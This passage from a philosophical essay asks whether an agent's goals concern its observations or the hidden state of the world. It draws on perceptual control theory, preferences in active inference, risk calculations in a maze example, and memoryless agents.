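Using this test on the thermostat by warming only its sensor wouldn't show whether its goal is about the reading or the room. The thermostat would let the room cool, which would keep its reading constant. But as Xu and Hubinger note, an agent that doesn't know its sensors can be fooled will act the same way whether it cares about its observations or the environment. A person with a faulty thermometer might also let the room get cold, despite wanting it warm. To find out which goal an agent has, we need to give it a choice between changing the reading and changing the room,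 and enough information to distinguish the two.

People don't always choose a perception over the real thing. Xu and Hubinger imagine Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. We can still describe her goal as being about observations if we suppose that she intensely dislikes observing herself enter the simulation. A perceptual control theorist could similarly say that Alice is controlling a higher-level perception, such as the sense of living a real life.

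But "perception" now covers any signal the agent computes from its history, such as the 0.8 that an agent in the maze calculates from the sign. That signal is an internal state rather than an observation. An agent that acts to raise the probability that it is at the treasure, and refuses to tamper with the calculation, has the kind of goal that "world-directed" was meant to describe. So we can accept that all behaviour controls perception in this broad sense without accepting that all goals are about observations.

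Some of Powers's statements suggest a more radical view. In *An Introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, he writes that a control system "knows" only what it senses. *The Control of Perception and the Construction of Reality* argues that on Powers's model, organisms construct their experiential world. The world can affect an agent's choices only by affecting the agent, but this applies to every agent, including those that track hidden state very well. If this fact made all goals about observations, whether an agent tracks hidden state would be irrelevant to what its goals are about.

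### Preferences in active inference

Active inference is a framework from neuroscience that treats perception and action as probabilistic inference. An agent has a model of how hidden states change and produce observations, and it favors plans with low expected free energy. One part of expected free energy, called risk, measures how much the agent's predicted outcomes differ from its preferred ones. The framework is often explained in terms of avoiding surprising observations, which might suggest that its agents' goals are about observations.

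Researchers using active inference define preferences over either observations or hidden states. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) describes "canonical" active inference with preferences over observed outcomes, while *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) presents a standard formula with preferences over hidden states. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) mostly uses preferences over what sensors receive, but notes that preferences over hidden states are sometimes more convenient. Other versions describe how a system appears from outside. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), systems will look as if they are avoiding paths through external states that differ from their preferences.

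Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show how the two kinds of preference relate. Let the matrix $A$ give the probability of each observation in each state. Preferences over states, $C_s$, then determine preferences over observations:

$$C_o = A C_s$$

A goal about observations can't always be converted into a goal about hidden states. In one example, each of two states produces its own observation 60% of the time and the other's 40% of the time. An agent that wants the first observation 80% of the time would need to assign the states probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible. Even if it were always in the first state, it would receive the first observation only 60% of the time.

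Different preferences over states can also lead to the same preferences over observations, as in the picture room. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives 0.98 to being at the treasure, 0.01 to being in the picture room and 0.01 to being in an empty arm. The treasure and the picture both produce the treasure image, so the preferred distribution over observations gives 0.99 to the image and 0.01 to "junction". If $P$ is the distribution the agent predicts and $C$ the one it prefers, the risk is

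$$\sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{C(x)}$$

After an "up" sign, this gives:

| Exit | Risk over observations | Risk over states |
|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Picture room | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Each state here produces only one observation, so if there is nothing left to learn about the maze, risk is the only term in expected free energy that can be nonzero. An agent that minimises risk over observations enters the picture room, while one that minimises risk over states takes the upper arm. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) permits replacing one kind of risk with the other when a divergence between distributions over hidden states is small. In the picture room that divergence is about 4.6, because under the agent's preferences the image would usually come from treasure, but here it always comes from a picture.

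Both agents have the same model of the maze and the same belief about where the treasure is. They differ only in what their preferences are about. The first premise of the argument is right for an agent that calculates risk over states, because it has to represent those states to do the calculation. But a trained network may make decisions in some other way.

An agent's preferences can affect what it learns to represent. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four agents in a grid world where they could see the full state. The agents differed in how strongly they preferred the goal and whether they also had intermediate goals. Those with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the environment. A poor model may therefore be partly a result of an agent's goals, which makes it risky to infer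 the goals from the model.

### What "only coherently" could mean

We can say without contradiction that an agent that doesn't track hidden state has goals about the world. For example, we can say that the absent-minded driver wants to get home, or that a maze-runner without memory follows the sign because it wants to be at the treasure, though we may lack evidence for such descriptions. The argument's conclusion is therefore false if it means that describing such an agent as having goals about anything other than its observations is contradictory.

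The claim could instead be that only an observation-level goal would explain what the agent does. This is plausible for the thermostat, which acts by comparing the reading with the set point, but much less plausible for the maze-runner. The best explanation of why the maze-runner went up may be that it has learned to follow signs. To explain why it learned this, we have to mention that the developer rewarded it for reaching the treasure. Neither explanation involves a future observation that the agent is trying to receive.

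The most promising version of the argument that such an agent's goals are only about observations concerns prediction. A memoryless agent's choices depend only on its current observation, apart from any randomness, so moving the treasure while leaving the observation the same can't change what it does. A goal of being at the treasure therefore doesn't help predict how the agent will respond to the move, and neither does a goal of seeing the treasure image, since the agent can't tell that its prospects of seeing the image have changed.

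The two goals can still lead to different behavior when the relevant evidence is visible. Suppose the agent has learned in other tasks to understand written notices, and we put a notice next to the "up" sign saying that the sign points to the wrong arm 80% of the time. An agent that wants to be at the treasure should turn down, while one that follows signs will turn up. If we also add a room clearly labelled as having a picture of the treasure, an agent that wants to see the treasure image should go there. None of these agents needs memory, so we can sometimes find good evidence of a world-directed goal in an agent that tracks nothing over time.

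The argument does support a narrower claim about particular variables. If no information about a hidden variable reaches an agent's decisions, then a goal about that variable can't explain or predict how the agent responds when the variable changes. In the engine study, no information about wear seems to reach the reward-trained agent's decisions, which is a good reason to leave wear out of our description of its goal. But this doesn't show that its goal is only about sensor readings, because the agent still tracks fouling.
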